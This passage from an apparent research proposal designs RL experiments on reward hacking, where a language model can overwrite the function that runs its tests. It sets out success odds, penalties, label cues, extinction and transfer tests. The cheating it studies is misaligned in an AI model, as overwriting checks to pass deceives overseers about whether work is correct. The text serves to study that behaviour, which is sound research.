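Researchers could test the idea directly in the environment from *Steering RL Training*, where a model can overwrite the function that runs the tests, because they can switch this loophole on or off. The environment also records whether the model tried to overwrite the function and whether its solution was really correct, so researchers don't have to rely on a fallible monitor.

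The experiment would test every combination of three factors: the probability *q* that a shortcut succeeds (0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1), the points lost for a failed shortcut (zero or one), and whether the prompt contains a useful cue. Each prompt would name one of two scoring programs, A or B. In the cue condition, overwriting the tests would work under A and fail under B. In the other condition, the labels would be random. The prompts would look the same in both conditions, so only the information in the label would differ. The researcher would redraw the outcome each time a problem came up, to stop the model memorizing on which problems the shortcut works.

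This gives 16 cells, but only 11 distinct payoffs, because a label adds no information when the shortcut always or never works, and the loss doesn't matter when the shortcut always works.

The problems should be hard enough that honest work succeeds about 10% of the time, with new problems replacing those the model learns to solve. The payoff threshold is then 10% without a loss and 55% with one. Without a cue, a shortcut that works a quarter or half of the time is worthwhile in the first case and not in the second. The hypotheses make these predictions for the end of training:

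| *q* | Useful cue | Loss | General restraint | Discrimination | Expected-value reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No label can help | 0 or 1 | Little cheating anywhere | Little in training, possibly more in unfamiliar environments | Little, unless the model hears that the odds have improved |
| 0.25 or 0.5 | No | 0 | Less than at *q* = 1, in training and elsewhere | Frequent under both labels | Frequent, mainly on problems the model can't solve |
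| 0.25 or 0.5 | No | 1 | Little anywhere | Little in training, possibly more in unfamiliar environments | Little, unless the stated odds exceed 55% |
| 0.25 or 0.5 | Yes | 0 | Less than at *q* = 1, even under A | Frequent under A, rare under B | Same as discrimination, but stated odds override the label |
| 0.25 or 0.5 | Yes | 1 | Little under either label | Frequent under A, rare under B | Same as discrimination, but stated odds override the label |
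| 1 | No label can help | 0 or 1 | Frequent everywhere | Frequent everywhere | Frequent, unless the model hears that the odds have worsened |

The predictions for 0.25 and 0.5 differ mainly in degree. For example, with a useful cue, a model that discriminates perfectly would cheat in a quarter of rollouts at 0.25 and in half at 0.5.

### When the shortcut stops working

In a second phase, the shortcut would fail every time in every cell and carry no penalty. Partial reinforcement predicts that cheating will decline most slowly after *q* = 0.25 and fastest after *q* = 1. The average policy-gradient update predicts no difference if the models start this phase with similar policies. If the models have instead trained for the same length of time, it predicts the slowest decline after *q* = 1, because those models will have the strongest habit of cheating.

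The researcher therefore needs both comparisons. For the first, each run would start the second phase from the point where it first cheated in half of its rollouts, or in half of those under label A if the cue is useful. At that point, a group of 16 rollouts contains about eight honest attempts and has a 57% chance of including a success, so most groups would provide a training signal. The researcher should also reset the optimizer to clear its record of earlier rewards.

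Cheating should already be rare in cells where *q* = 0 and in cells with a loss and no useful cue, so these would show whether it stays rare. In cells with a useful cue, cheating should decline mainly under label A if the model has learned to tell the labels apart. A model that reasons about expected value should also cheat less once the prompt credibly states that overwriting no longer works, even before any further training.

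Once cheating fell below 1%, the researcher would train each model on unrelated mathematics for a while and test it again. If cheating came back without being rewarded, this would resemble spontaneous recovery. The researcher would then let the shortcut work again and count the steps until the model cheated in half of its rollouts.

### Controls for reward and initial cheating

Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of answers. With 256 rollouts per step, this is about one attempt every four or five steps, so when each run found the shortcut would depend on luck. EleutherAI also made slow progress in getting models to cheat. All cells should therefore start from the same copy of the model, trained on a few examples to cheat in about 10% of rollouts.

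Raising *q* also raises the average reward, so an apparent effect of uncertainty could come from the average instead. Four extra cells would separate the two by giving every shortcut the same fixed reward. Without a loss, each overwrite would earn 0.5 points to match *q* = 0.5 and 0.25 points to match *q* = 0.25. With a loss, the matching rewards would be 0 and −0.5 points. If cheating persists longer after uncertain rewards than after fixed rewards with the same average, the uncertainty matters. The *q* = 0.25 runs could also continue until their shortcuts had earned as much total reward as those in the *q* = 1 runs. All cells should use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, because that division distorts the effect of the loss.

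*Steering RL Training* found that single runs were often misleading, because cheating tended either to take over or to stay rare. With ten runs per cell, a result of nine takeovers against three would be unlikely to arise by chance, but seven against four could easily do so. Twenty cells would need 200 runs. If each phase takes about three hours on four processors, the total would be roughly $16,000 at the prices *Steering RL Training* reports.

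### Tests in unfamiliar environments

The most informative test would use loopholes that work and that look nothing like the training tasks. EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit could supply them, and its collection also includes a secure scoring program for comparison. If a model that avoids the traps often cheated on these new tasks, that would be strong evidence against general restraint. Honest behaviour would be less conclusive, because the model might cheat only when it sees a sign that cheating is safe. Adding label A to the new tasks would help to settle this, since a return to cheating would show that the model had learned the cue.

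A researcher could test whether a model reasons about odds by stating in the prompt how often overwriting works, from 5% to 95%, and the penalty for failure. A model that compares expected rewards should start cheating at a success rate near 10% when failure carries no penalty, and near 55% when it loses a point. A model that cheats out of habit should respond much less to these changes. The researcher could also use the method of Højmark and colleagues to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether overwriting earns reward. Reading the model's reasoning would add evidence, but *Steering RL Training* switched reasoning off to save money, so this would require separate, more expensive runs. GPT-OSS 20B would be a good candidate because it readily carried cheating over to new exploits in EleutherAI's tests.

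The researcher could also repeat the *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 1 cells with different instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides five wordings, from a request to cheat at every opportunity to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. An irrelevant instruction of similar length would control for the effect that Riché and Warncke found. If permission to cheat reduced later cheating much more than the irrelevant instruction did, the meaning of a rewarded shortcut would matter as well as how often it worked.
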